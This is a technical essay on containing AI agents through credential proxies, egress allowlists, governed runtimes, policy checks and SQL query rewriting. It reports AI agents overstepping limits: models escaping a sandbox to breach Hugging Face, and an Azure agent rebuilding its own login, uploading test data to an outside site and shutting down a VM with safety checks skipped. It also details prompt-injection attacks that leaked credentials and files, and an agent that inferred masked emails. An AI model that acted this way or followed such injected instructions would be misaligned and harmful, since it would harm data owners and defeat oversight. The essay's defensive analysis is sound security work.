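A script can copy only what it can read, which includes its own memory, the files and environment variables in the sandbox, and the replies it receives. If a key is in none of these places, no injected instruction or malicious library in the sandbox can reveal it. The remaining risk is that an outside service repeats the key in a reply.

Developers often store a key in a secrets manager, then copy it into an environment variable when the sandbox starts. OpenAI warns that this still exposes the key to the agent's code. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, any command can read environment variables, and so can anyone who uses the same environment. Anthropic tells users not to put keys in them, although it does not yet offer a dedicated secrets store.

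The sandbox still needs a credential to prove to the proxy which session is calling, and that credential should be nearly useless for anything else. OpenAI's hosted agents, for example, use two keys. The application's key, which stays outside the sandbox, can create sessions and run models. The agent's code can read the key inside the sandbox, but that key can only connect an environment to the service.

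Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early version of the service ran the agent's software, its credentials and the code it wrote in one container. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic changed the design for this reason.

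Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do. It decided that this alone would rely on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and that the assumption would become less safe as models improved. It instead put the tokens where the agent's code cannot reach them and moved the agent's software out of the container. Moving the software also cut the typical wait for the first word of a response by about 60%, because the model could begin without waiting for a container.

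Code in the sandbox can still use the access a key gives, even when the key is kept outside. Ana's script cannot read the ticket system's key, but it can request every refund ticket, and the proxy will add the key to each request. Security engineers call such a proxy a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Podala Narasimha proposes sending a credential that names both the user and the agent, so that the receiving service allows only what both are permitted to do.

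A copied key would still be much more useful to the attacker, who could use it from any computer until it expired or the company revoked it. Without the key, the attacker has to work through Ana's session while it lasts, and the proxy checks and logs every request.

### Anthropic's git proxy

Claude Code on the web shows how these parts fit together. It works on code in git repositories hosted on GitHub. A repository keeps the history of a project, and git lets people develop changes on separate branches. A developer's GitHub token may give access to many repositories, so it would be valuable to an attacker.

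When Claude runs a git command, the git program in the sandbox contacts Anthropic's proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies the credential and then examines the operation. If the command would upload changes, the proxy checks the repository and confirms that the changes are going to the session's working branch. According to Anthropic, the proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub only after these checks.

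Suppose a file in the project contains an injected instruction to steal the token. Code that follows the instruction will not find the token anywhere in the sandbox. If the instruction is to overwrite the project's main branch, the proxy blocks the attempt. Requests to GitHub's API for a repository that the user has not attached to the session also fail.

The code can still upload harmful changes or a confidential file to its own branch, because the proxy checks where an upload is going but not what it contains. The branch restriction lets a colleague review changes before they reach the main version, but if the repository is public, anyone could read the confidential file before that review.

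For git, Managed Agents instead uses a repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox at the start, then adds the token to git's settings there so that later uploads work. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token, but git normally keeps such settings in a plain file that any code in the sandbox could read. Unless Anthropic stores the token some other way, this method protects it less well than the proxy does.

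### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. It had access to both the credentials and a way to send them. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that this attack was repeatable but is little evidence of how often phishing works in general.

The request came from the user, so there was little for the model's own defences to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on the environment are effective in such a case. A file rule could have kept the credentials out of reach, and an egress rule could have blocked the upload whatever the reason for it.

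"Only" is a little strong, because credentials that expired within minutes would have been much less useful to a thief, though they would not have stopped the theft.

Users must also be unable to waive the limits. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, and the user can approve access when a command tries to contact a new domain. An employee who has just pasted in the prompt in good faith may well approve the domain too. According to Anthropic, administrators can set Claude Code to block unlisted domains automatically. They can also list credential files and variables that sandboxed commands must not read. Claude's built-in file-reading tool needs a separate rule because it runs outside the sandbox.

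After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a unique marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### How files left through an approved domain

An allowlist would have blocked the address used in the phishing exercise. But in a case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office workers, the data left through an address on the allowlist.

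Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, first reported the gap in October 2025 in another product, the chat service claude.ai. The sandbox's default network setting was labelled "Package managers only", but it also allowed access to `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Anthropic's services. Rehberger showed that injected instructions could make Claude send a user's data through that address to someone else's Anthropic account.

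Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. As a fix, Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The gap was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In it, a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file of instructions from the internet that is supposed to help with the analysis. The file also contains hidden text, with instructions for Claude and an API key that belongs to the attacker. (An API key identifies the account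 on whose behalf a program is calling.)

When the user asked for an analysis, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded one of the documents to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for Claude to work with. Because the request carried the attacker's key, the document went into the attacker's account. The document contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

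The isolation worked throughout. The code stayed inside its virtual machine and read only what the user had shared. The egress proxy let its request through because the destination was on the list of permitted hosts. Anthropic could hardly have left that host off the list, because Cowork cannot function without it.

Anthropic also says the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. That seems overstated, since Rehberger found that Claude refused many of his earlier attempts as suspicious. But an attacker can keep trying until one version works. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 sent out customer records through the same gap. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show only that the attack was possible with both models.

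At the time, Anthropic advised users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that this was unfair to people who are not programmers. The objection seems right, because Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands.

Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry that virtual machine's own session token, so the code can no longer use a different key to upload files to a stranger's account. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from the web for the code.

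Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because the upload looked the same as an ordinary customer storing a file in that customer's own account. The request could be identified as coming from someone else's Cowork session only from inside the virtual machine. However, the proxy sits on the same side of the boundary as the untrusted code, so code that took over the virtual machine's kernel might be able to bypass it. This would be harder if the proxy ran elsewhere on the user's computer.

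OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, works slightly differently. According to NVIDIA, when code in the sandbox calls a model, a router outside the sandbox removes any credentials the code supplied and adds the owner's. The request therefore goes out under the owner's account even if the code supplied an attacker's key.

### What each allowlist entry grants

After the Cowork case, Anthropic began to think of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations, because allowing a domain makes every function behind it available to the code, and so to an attacker who controls the code.

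People approve the JavaScript package registry npm, for example, so that agents can install libraries, but anyone with a free account can also publish there. PromptArmor warns that injected instructions could make an agent publish confidential data as a package for the attacker to download. Anthropic gives a similar warning about allowing all of `github.com`.

| Allowlist entry | Why a company adds it | What else it lets the code do | A narrower rule |
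|---|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | The agent needs its model | Upload files to any Anthropic account | Accept only the session's own token |
| npm registry | Scripts need libraries | Publish data as a package | Allow downloads only |
| `github.com` | The agent works on stored code | Send data to an attacker's repository | Allow only named repositories and branches |
| `tickets.example.com` | Ana wants the reasons for refunds | Reply to the attacker's ticket | Allow reading only |

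Products already support some of these narrower rules. For example, NVIDIA's documentation includes a policy that limits an agent's GitHub access to a single repository. Enforcing such a rule requires reading the request, because a proxy that filters only by host name can only allow or block an entire domain. A company that chooses not to decrypt traffic can still route sensitive services through separate tools outside the sandbox. These tools make the authenticated requests and give the code only a few functions to call.

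An approved service may also have flaws. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI (2026) describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment through a package service they had permission to use, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. In *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, an analysis for the software company GitLab, Abeles argues that code that takes over a service on the allowlist can reach whatever that service can reach, so companies should protect the service as if it were exposed to the internet and restrict what it can contact.

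The most reliable way to deal with a risky entry is to do without it. If a sandbox starts from a snapshot that already contains pandas, Ana's script may not need a package registry. If the script does need another library, the company can block the registry after installing it, before the script receives any data.

Some traffic bypasses the allowlist. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connectors to outside services send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so they work even if their hosts are not on the list. The connection to Anthropic's API also stays open when the user sets network access to none. Anthropic notes that on a developer's machine, the allowlist does not limit Claude's own tool for fetching web pages, and local connectors run with the user's full access.

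Data from the sandbox can also leave by these routes. If Ana's script prints the 400 rows it is allowed to read, they enter the model's context, and an injected instruction could then make the agent email them or put them in a web request. The sandbox's proxy would not record the transfer, because the script never opened a connection.

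## Runtimes that allow only approved operations on data

A proxy can let Ana's script read support tickets and stop it from posting replies. But the proxy has to infer the script's actions from its web requests, and someone has to write rules that fit each service's addresses and methods. A governed code runtime replaces the script's network connection with a short list of named functions, such as `read_orders` and `read_tickets`. Each call leaves the sandbox as a structured message, and software outside checks it against a policy, links it to a user and logs it.

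### Functions in place of a network connection

Cloudflare built a runtime of this kind on its V8 isolates. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that its software fetches the list of tools from each connected MCP service and converts it into functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared data types. The model reads the declarations and writes a program that calls the functions. Inside the sandbox, the standard functions for opening a network connection raise an error. The program has one object for each approved service, and a call to that object goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which adds the access token and contacts the service.

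Security engineers call such an object a capability, because holding it lets the code act. If Ana's script has no function for sending email, an injected instruction to email the customer records fails. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic, because a list of functions is clear to both the supervisor and the model. With a filter, the supervisor may struggle to tell which requests a service needs, and the model has to guess which ones will get through.

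OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar runtime, also based on V8. Programs in it have no network access or general filesystem and cannot install packages, so an agent that used it for Ana's analysis could not use pandas.

Allowing code to call only approved functions restricts it little if those functions are broad. Carey, in a later post also called *Code Mode*, describes a Cloudflare service that gives agents access to the company's entire API, with more than 2,500 endpoints, through two tools. One lets the model search for endpoints, and the other runs the model's code, which can call `cloudflare.request()` with any method and path. The tools' descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if each endpoint had its own tool. But a rule that allows `cloudflare.request()` allows almost any API operation, so the effective limit is the set of permissions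 the user approves when connecting the agent.

### One call to the orders table

AWS released a policy service for agents' tool calls in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts each call and checks it against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. The rule below adapts an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* to Ana's case and shortens the gateway name.

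```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"OrdersTool__read_orders",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"sales-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "ana" &&
  context.input.region == "US"
};
```

The first part names the kind of user, the function and the gateway. The `when` part requires the user to be Ana and the `region` argument to be "US". The gateway blocks anything that no rule permits, so the company does not need a second rule to deny her access to the EU rows.

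A company could combine this gateway with the runtime in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, which runs Python. When Ana's script reaches `read_orders(region="US")`, it pauses, and the company's own application receives the function's name, its arguments and an identifier for the run of code that made the call. The application then adds Ana's identity from her login. The script must not be able to set this identity, because a hijacked script could then supply the finance director's instead.

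The runtime then checks the arguments. `region` must be a string from a fixed list, and the call may not contain extra fields. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* gives working code for this order, in which the gateway checks the structure of a request, then calls a policy engine, and only then queues the job for a short-lived runner.

The Cedar rule matches, so the application runs a prepared query with its own database password, masks the email addresses and returns 400 rows. The script resumes, computes the refund rates and prints them. If the script had requested "EU", it would have received an error. It could retry with other arguments, but every attempt would go through the same check.

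AWS's gateway also hides functions that a user could never call. AWS notes that the gateway has to list a function if any arguments could make a call succeed. Ana's agent would therefore see `read_orders` in the list, and the gateway would check whether "EU" is allowed only when the agent made a call with that value.

### Many calls from one script

A script can call `read_orders` once for each of the past 52 weeks and do the arithmetic itself. Only what the script prints is returned to the model, but the application receives all 52 calls and can reject any of them. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, even when OpenAI hosts the program making the call.

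The savings depend on the task. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that loads only the tool descriptions it needs uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000. Anthropic reports that calling tools from code cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needed only one or two calls, the same method cost about 8% more and scores did not change.

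The software around the model can also replace sensitive values with placeholders. In Anthropic's version, the model receives a row of contact details with a label in place of the email address, and the software restores the real address when the script passes the row to another service. Anthropic says developers can use the same mechanism to set fixed rules about where data may go.

Keeping data out of the model's context can also keep out an attack. If Ana's script only counts refund tickets by product, the model never reads the hostile ticket, so the instructions inside it can't affect the model. But Ana also wants to know why customers asked for refunds, and the model probably has to read some of the text to answer that.

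Human approval is hard to fit into a running script. According to its documentation, Cloudflare's *Codemode* leaves out any tool that needs approval because it cannot yet pause a program to wait for a decision. Anthropic's runtime does pause, but the call times out after about four minutes. OpenAI's runtime can wait for approval of some calls, though OpenAI still recommends that the model change data through single, direct calls.

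### A test of checks outside the agent

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured how much a policy check of this kind prevents. They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a version of the system in production. In their design, the data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and an agent's builder can add only rules that tighten those limits. The check can refuse a call, narrow a query, and remove records or fields from the reply before they reach the model.

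The team wrote 71 tasks for agents that used simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which manages IT requests. They ran 3,621 trials with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change.

In the main comparison, all the agents had a prompt with six rules for handling data. The failure rate was 57.6% without the policy check and 0.2% with it. Some scenarios had many more variants than others. When the team weighted scenarios equally, the check reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points. In 20 of the 71 tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted after each reply. On those tasks, 173 of 231 completed runs failed without the check, and 2 of 227 failed with it.

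The six prompt rules were much less effective by themselves. They cut the share of answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the model's context in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%. The rules mostly stopped the models from repeating data they had already received. Having a second model review each answer had the same weakness, because the review came after the data had reached the agent and after any forbidden change. With this reviewer, 58.6% of trials failed.

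This is good evidence for putting the check outside the agent. It is weaker evidence about scripts, because the study tested the boundary around tool calls, not a sandbox running generated code. A script could make far more calls than the agents in these trials, and so find far more combinations.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft reached a similar design after running its Azure SRE Agent on live systems for a year. The agent investigates and repairs faults in services on Microsoft's cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running). *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, August 2026) describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led Microsoft to rebuild the agent.

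- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. It read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to a file.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot, and lacking a tool for reading images, it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition website.
- It came across a password in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the password in its long-term memory, along with a reminder that the password was off limits.
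- It had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third. The agent recalled an earlier case where a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

Microsoft first separated the software that controls the agent from the code the agent writes. That code now runs in a microVM with outgoing connections blocked by default. The agent can freely install packages and start programs inside the microVM, but it can no longer read or change the software that controls it.

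The second change was to hide real credentials from programs. When a program such as git asks for a password, it gets a placeholder, which an external proxy swaps for a real credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a placeholder issued for uploading a branch to one repository doesn't work for any other repository. Existing programs need no changes, so this is easier to adopt than a new set of functions.

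Microsoft also limits what the agent may do with valid access. The agent can read freely, but it needs a person's approval for every change and cannot delete anything. The fourth layer is for agents that a team shares. Before the model starts work, the role of the person asking determines which tools, memory and credentials are available, so a junior employee cannot use the agent to get an administrator's access.

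Microsoft is still testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them. The password incident showed the need for such a filter. Microsoft is also building a separate guard that would score each action on what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence for it is current, and would let low-risk changes through without approval. Had this guard been in place, it should have stopped the shutdown because safety checks were missing.

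Microsoft's article is a useful account of failures and the design that followed, but it doesn't show how well the design works, because it gives no figures for attacks stopped, mistakes prevented or time saved. In places, Microsoft's documentation also describes less strict controls than the article does. As of June, Microsoft listed "Unrestricted" as the default network mode for customers and recommended a stricter one for production. Microsoft also describes an autonomous mode and says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. The agent is therefore not limited to a short list of approved functions, and its restrictions depend largely on how the customer configures it.

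### Bauplan: changing data on a branch

A bad change to data, unlike a disclosure, can be held in a staging area until someone has checked it. Bauplan, a lakehouse platform for companies, does this by applying ideas from git to tables. A lakehouse stores tables as files in cheap cloud storage and adds database features on top.

Most changes in a lakehouse come from pipelines, which are chains of steps that turn raw tables into finished ones. Suppose Ana's company wants a dashboard of refund rates. An agent writes one function that cleans the refund records in `orders` and a second that computes the rate for each product. In Bauplan, the second might look like this:

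```python
@bauplan.model(materialization="REPLACE")
@bauplan.python("3.11", pip={"pandas": "2.0"})
def refund_rates(refunds=bauplan.Model("clean_refunds")):
    return compute_rates(refunds)
```

The function declares the table, Python version and packages it needs. It takes tables as input and returns a table, and the platform does all the reading and writing. The code never gets access to the underlying files, according to *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025). The platform can therefore check permissions whenever a function requests a table, and compare the declared packages with a list of approved ones.

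Each function runs in its own container, with no internet access. Two functions in one pipeline can use different versions of pandas.

*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) describes how a platform runs a data pipeline. The platform opens a temporary branch, a private version of the company's tables. It fetches the rows the pipeline needs, runs the functions and writes the results to the branch. If every step succeeds, it merges the branch into `main`, the version everyone else uses, and all the new tables appear there at once. If any step fails, `main` stays as it was, and the branch remains open so someone can investigate. Creating a branch uses few resources, even with billions of rows, because it stores only the changes.

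Ordinary lakehouse tables protect against a half-finished write to a single table, but not against a pipeline that fails after updating only some of its tables. If the step that cleans the refunds succeeds and the next one crashes, the dashboard could combine new refund records with last week's rates. Bauplan prevents this by merging the changes to all the tables together.

Branches also let several agents work at once without seeing each other's unfinished changes. Neither paper tests this with large numbers of agents, and Tagliabue and Greco call it perhaps the main challenge for such systems.

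A run can finish without an error and still produce nonsense, so Bauplan adds another check before an agent's work reaches `main`. The data's owner writes a verifier, a function that examines the branch and returns true or false. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s method in which the supplier of an untrusted program must provide evidence that it meets the user's safety conditions. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that Bauplan's verifiers are less rigorous. They test whether the tables look right for the business and do not prove anything about the code.

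A verifier for the refund table might require every product to appear exactly once, with a rate between 0 and 1. If the branch passes, an engineer can review it before the merge. A company can require this review by denying the agent permission to merge. If a mistake gets through, the company can restore an earlier version of the tables.

### The pipeline-repair prototype

Tagliabue and Greco built a prototype to see whether an agent could repair a broken pipeline under these rules. They chose repairs because these take up much of data engineers' time and are hard even for experts. The two-step test pipeline used New York taxi data. The researchers broke it by recreating a real problem in which programs that used pandas 2.0 crashed after the release of version 2.0 of NumPy, a mathematical library.

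The agent worked in a loop, writing Python that called Bauplan's tools. It could read logs from failed runs, query tables, create branches and start new runs. When it concluded that it had fixed the pipeline, a verifier outside the loop determined whether the branch was safe to merge.

In a sample run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent read the logs, examined the tables, changed the declared packages and tested the repair on a branch. Other models varied widely in success rate, token use and number of tool calls. GPT-5-mini failed, but the researchers saw no disruption or unsafe behaviour in the lakehouse.

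Tagliabue and Greco present this as a demonstration, not a benchmark, and publish no success rates. The demonstration shows that one agent could repair one kind of fault, and that an incompetent agent did no damage. Nobody tried to make the agent do harm. A model's failure to fix a package conflict also barely tests the safeguards, because a pipeline that still crashes never reaches a merge. A harder test would use a repair that runs without crashing but gives wrong answers.

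### Rules and checks that miss something

The verifier for the refund table would accept such a repair. If the agent's code counts cancelled orders as refunds, every product still appears once and every rate is still between 0 and 1. Tagliabue and Greco answer that agents can't slip hidden errors into production more easily than people can. That seems fair if a person reviews each merge with care, but less reassuring if agents produce changes faster than anyone can review them.

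Policy rules have the same problem, and even published examples contain mistakes. The rule for Ana is based on an AWS example that is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the AWS rule tests for amounts under 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. InfoQ's example is meant to allow changes on weekdays between 09:00 and 17:00 UTC, but the code uses New York time, so it would approve a change at 20:00 UTC. The code also checks a plan's fingerprint before approving it, but nothing ensures that the runner carries out that same plan. InfoQ acknowledges this gap and describes the code as a reference design not ready for production.

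Many instructions can't become rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates a clinical agent's written policy, which has 56 points in eight sections, into Cedar. It keeps only the points that a program can test from recorded calls. Four of the eight sections produced no rules because applying them requires judging the meaning of what the agent writes.

Software can find some errors in the rules themselves. For example, Cedar's analysis tools detect rules that conflict or have no effect. But Millstone and colleagues point out that such tools cannot check whether a valid rule is what the organisation intended, and leave that judgement to the data owner.

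A rule also has no effect on a route it does not cover. Microsoft found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool that skipped the check, and that an outside MCP service could quietly expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved them. Microsoft closed both gaps and now asks, for any control, whether the agent could achieve the same effect another way.

### Permitted calls that combine into harm

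If Ana's script may both read orders and reply to tickets, it can leak customer records by combining the two, even though each call passes its own check. The simplest defence is to withhold one of the two functions. A task that only involves reading can be done without the reply function.

Some tasks need both, so AWS has added rules that depend on earlier calls. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it looked up the same account within the past hour. A rule can also count earlier calls or add up their amounts.

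Timing makes these rules easy to get wrong. InfoQ (2026) retells an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 limit sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests stops the third. Rules about earlier calls can express more, but Cedar's analysis tools do not work on them.

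The history also covers only one session, and AWS leaves the caller to supply the session's identifier. If the agent's code could choose that identifier, it could start a new session with an empty history, so the company's application should set the identifier instead.

A series of reads that each look harmless can also expose hidden data. In one of the trials by Millstone and colleagues, the policy hid a column of email addresses but still let the agent filter by it. The agent asked how many records contained "@partner" and found two. It then found one match each for "yara" and "singh", which revealed much of what the policy was hiding. In four other trials, an agent worked out a full email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. The researchers suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups or limiting the number of queries, but they tested none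 of these.

Bauplan's merge partly solves this problem for changes to data, because the verifier examines the combined result of all the steps. But a branch holds back only changes to tables, so it can't undo other actions, such as sending an email. A pipeline could also copy restricted rows into a new table that more people are allowed to read, unless the verifier checks for this.

### What narrow functions cost

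Agents write code so that developers don't have to predict every question, but a fixed list of functions means developers must again predict some of them. If `read_orders` can filter by region but not by payment method, Ana's agent has to fetch more rows than it needs or give up. Someone also has to describe each function precisely before a policy can govern it. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their results. Without that declaration, a policy can't reliably remove a sensitive field.

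In their own trials, agents completed 79.1% of tasks without the policy check and 60.9% with it. Part of that drop was intended, since ten of the 71 tasks required something forbidden. But agents completed only 71.7% of the 54 tasks where the check was supposed to trim the request or the reply and let the work continue. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, too few to show how often the check would obstruct ordinary work.

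Millstone and colleagues reply that much of the lost work was unsafe. The share of tasks in which the agent finished the permitted part without a leak rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. A model graded those outcomes, but a second model found a similar rise.

Microsoft and Cloudflare argue instead that strict limits at the boundary allow more freedom inside it. Ana's script can sort, join and chart its 400 rows in any way without needing permission, because nothing it does with them inside the sandbox affects anyone else.

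Developers can also make the functions more flexible. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of `query_database`, which accepts any SQL query. Ana's agent could use this one function to ask nearly any question about the orders. But the whole query is a single text argument, so a rule that checks typed arguments can't determine which rows and columns it would return. A separate check has to analyze the query to determine that.

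## How access control on individual queries works

Query-level access control works out which data a SQL query would return. It then refuses the query or, more often, rewrites it before the database runs it.

### One query from Ana's agent

Suppose Ana's script can call `query_database`, and a gateway stands between that function and the database. To find out which products customers send back, the script submits this query:

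```sql
SELECT o.product, o.email, o.refunded
FROM orders AS o
WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-10-01';
```

Ana is allowed to see only the US rows, with email addresses masked. The query includes neither rule, but it is safe whether or not the agent was given them.

The gateway first identifies who is making the query. As with `read_orders`, it takes Ana's identity from her login rather than from the script, and the agent's identity from the session.

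Next, a parser turns the query text into a tree with separate nodes for tables, columns and conditions. The gateway can then reject anything other than a single `SELECT`. Searching the raw text for the word "orders" would be much less reliable, since a table's name can appear in a comment, and a query can read the table through a view without naming it.

The gateway then looks up each name in the database's catalogue. It finds that `o` is an alias for `orders`, replaces any `*` with the actual columns, and traces any view back to the tables it reads from. If a table has no rule for Ana, the gateway refuses the query.

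Now it can add the row filter and the column mask. It replaces the reference to `orders` with a subquery that contains only what Ana may see:

```sql
SELECT o.product, o.email, o.refunded
FROM (
  SELECT product, refunded, order_date,
         '[hidden]' AS email
  FROM orders
  WHERE region = 'US'
) AS o
WHERE o.order_date >= '2026-10-01';
```

Because the mask is inside the subquery, a condition such as `o.email = 'yara@partner.example'` compares the guess with "[hidden]" and matches nothing. If the gateway masked only the final output, the agent could test guesses against the real addresses, as an agent did in the trials by Millstone and colleagues. However, masking inside the subquery also prevents Ana from counting distinct customers by email. Replacing each address with a consistent code would allow that, but it would also let her follow one customer's orders over time.

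A filter can also fail because of the values inserted into it. Suppose the filter takes the region from Ana's user profile, and someone has set that field to `x' OR '1'='1`. A gateway that pastes the value into the query as text would produce a condition that is true for every row. According to its documentation, the query rewriter BetweenRows prevents this by inserting the value into the parsed tree as a single string. That string matches no real region, so the query returns nothing.

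Finally, the database's planner chooses an efficient order for the steps, and the engine runs them. The gateway logs the original query and the rewritten one, along with Ana, the agent, the task and the number of rows returned. An investigator needs the original query to see what the script attempted, and the rewritten one to see what it could have received.

### Query modification since 1974

*Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification* (Stonebraker and Wong, 1974) describes the method for INGRES, an early relational database at Berkeley. In the paper's simplest example, an employee called Smith may see only his own record. When he asks for Jones's salary, the system adds this restriction to his query's condition, so the query can match only a record whose name is both Jones and Smith, and it returns nothing.

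Their algorithm handles each reference to a table in turn. It lists every column that the query uses from that table, including columns that appear only in conditions. It then finds the user's permissions that cover all of those columns. If the query's own condition is *Q* and the matching permissions carry the conditions *P₁*, *P₂* and so on, the new condition is:

*Q* AND (*P₁* OR *P₂* OR …)

Because the algorithm checks which columns a query uses together, an administrator can let someone see every salary as long as the query does not mention names or departments. The database then runs the rewritten query as usual, with no further checks. Stonebraker and Wong expected the overhead to be negligible in most cases, and noted that the extra condition sometimes lets the database use an index it would otherwise ignore.

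Rewriting can also remove rows the user is entitled to see. In another of their examples, Jones may see the names and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. When he asks for exactly those employees, his query refers to the table twice, once for the employee and once for the manager, and the algorithm restricts both references. He gets only the employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. A simpler query for names and salaries would have returned every employee he may see. An agent that phrases the same question in two ways may therefore get two different answers, without either query raising an error.

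Oracle later built the idea into its database as the Virtual Private Database, which Byun explains in the seminar slides *Access Control by Query Modification* (2004). An administrator attaches a policy function to a table. Whenever someone queries the table, Oracle calls the function and adds the condition it returns, such as `owner = USER`, to the query. The function can also use facts that Oracle stored at login, such as a customer number. Because the policy is attached to the table, it applies no matter which program sends the query.

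*Fine Grained Authorization Through Predicated Grants*, by Chaudhuri, Dutta and Sudarshan, extends SQL's permissions to individual cells, so a user can receive a row with a null in place of a forbidden value. Column masks work in much the same way today.

### When the filtered answer misleads

Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004) called silent rewriting the Truman model and proposed an alternative in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*. Byun summarises their objection to silent rewriting with the example of a student who may see only her own grades. She asks for the average grade of all students, and the database returns the average of her own grades without telling her that it changed the query.

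An agent is likely to pass such an error on, because nothing in the result would lead the model to doubt it. Suppose 40 of a company's 400 US orders and 30 of its 600 EU orders were refunded, for an overall refund rate of 7%. If Ana asks for "our refund rate" and the gateway silently adds `region = 'US'`, the agent reports 10%.

In the alternative, the non-Truman model, the database either runs a query unchanged or rejects it. A query is valid if, whatever the tables contain, the user could work out the same answer from the data she may see. A student can request her own average, for example, but a request for everyone's average produces an error. Some queries are valid only for the current data. If students may see averages for courses with more than ten students, the database has to check a course's enrolment before it decides, and its decision reveals something about that enrolment.

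Rejecting a query is less misleading than rewriting it, but it requires deciding whether two queries are equivalent, which is much harder than adding a condition. For an agent, a reasonable compromise is to rewrite the query and return the rows with a note that Ana's permissions limited the result. The note does not need to reveal the exact rule. The model can then write "10% of the US orders you can see".

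### Gateway, database engine and application code

A company can apply its rules in a gateway, in the database engine or in the application that its employees use.

| Where the check runs | What it can use | How a query can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The query text, the user, the agent and the task, across several databases | Connect to the database directly, or use SQL that the gateway's parser misreads |
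| Database engine | The actual tables and columns, including those behind views, and the data | Use an account exempt from the rules, or read the table's files without the engine |
| Application code | The user's login and the company's own business rules | Send SQL to the database without going through the application's functions |

A gateway is convenient when a company has several databases, but it has to interpret each query exactly as the database will. Otherwise it may check one table while the database reads another. Like the network proxy, the gateway also has to be the only route available to the agent's code.

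The engine has the exact list of tables it is about to read, which leaves less room for misinterpretation. But it has no information about the agent or the task unless another component supplies it.

AWS combines the two in a design for a customer-service agent. The company's data is in a data mesh, where each team manages its own tables and a central catalogue holds the permissions. When a customer asks where order 12345 is, the gateway offers the agent only the tools its token allows. One tool lists the permitted tables. Another describes the columns of `customer_orders` but leaves out the payment method and billing address, so those columns never appear in the model's input.

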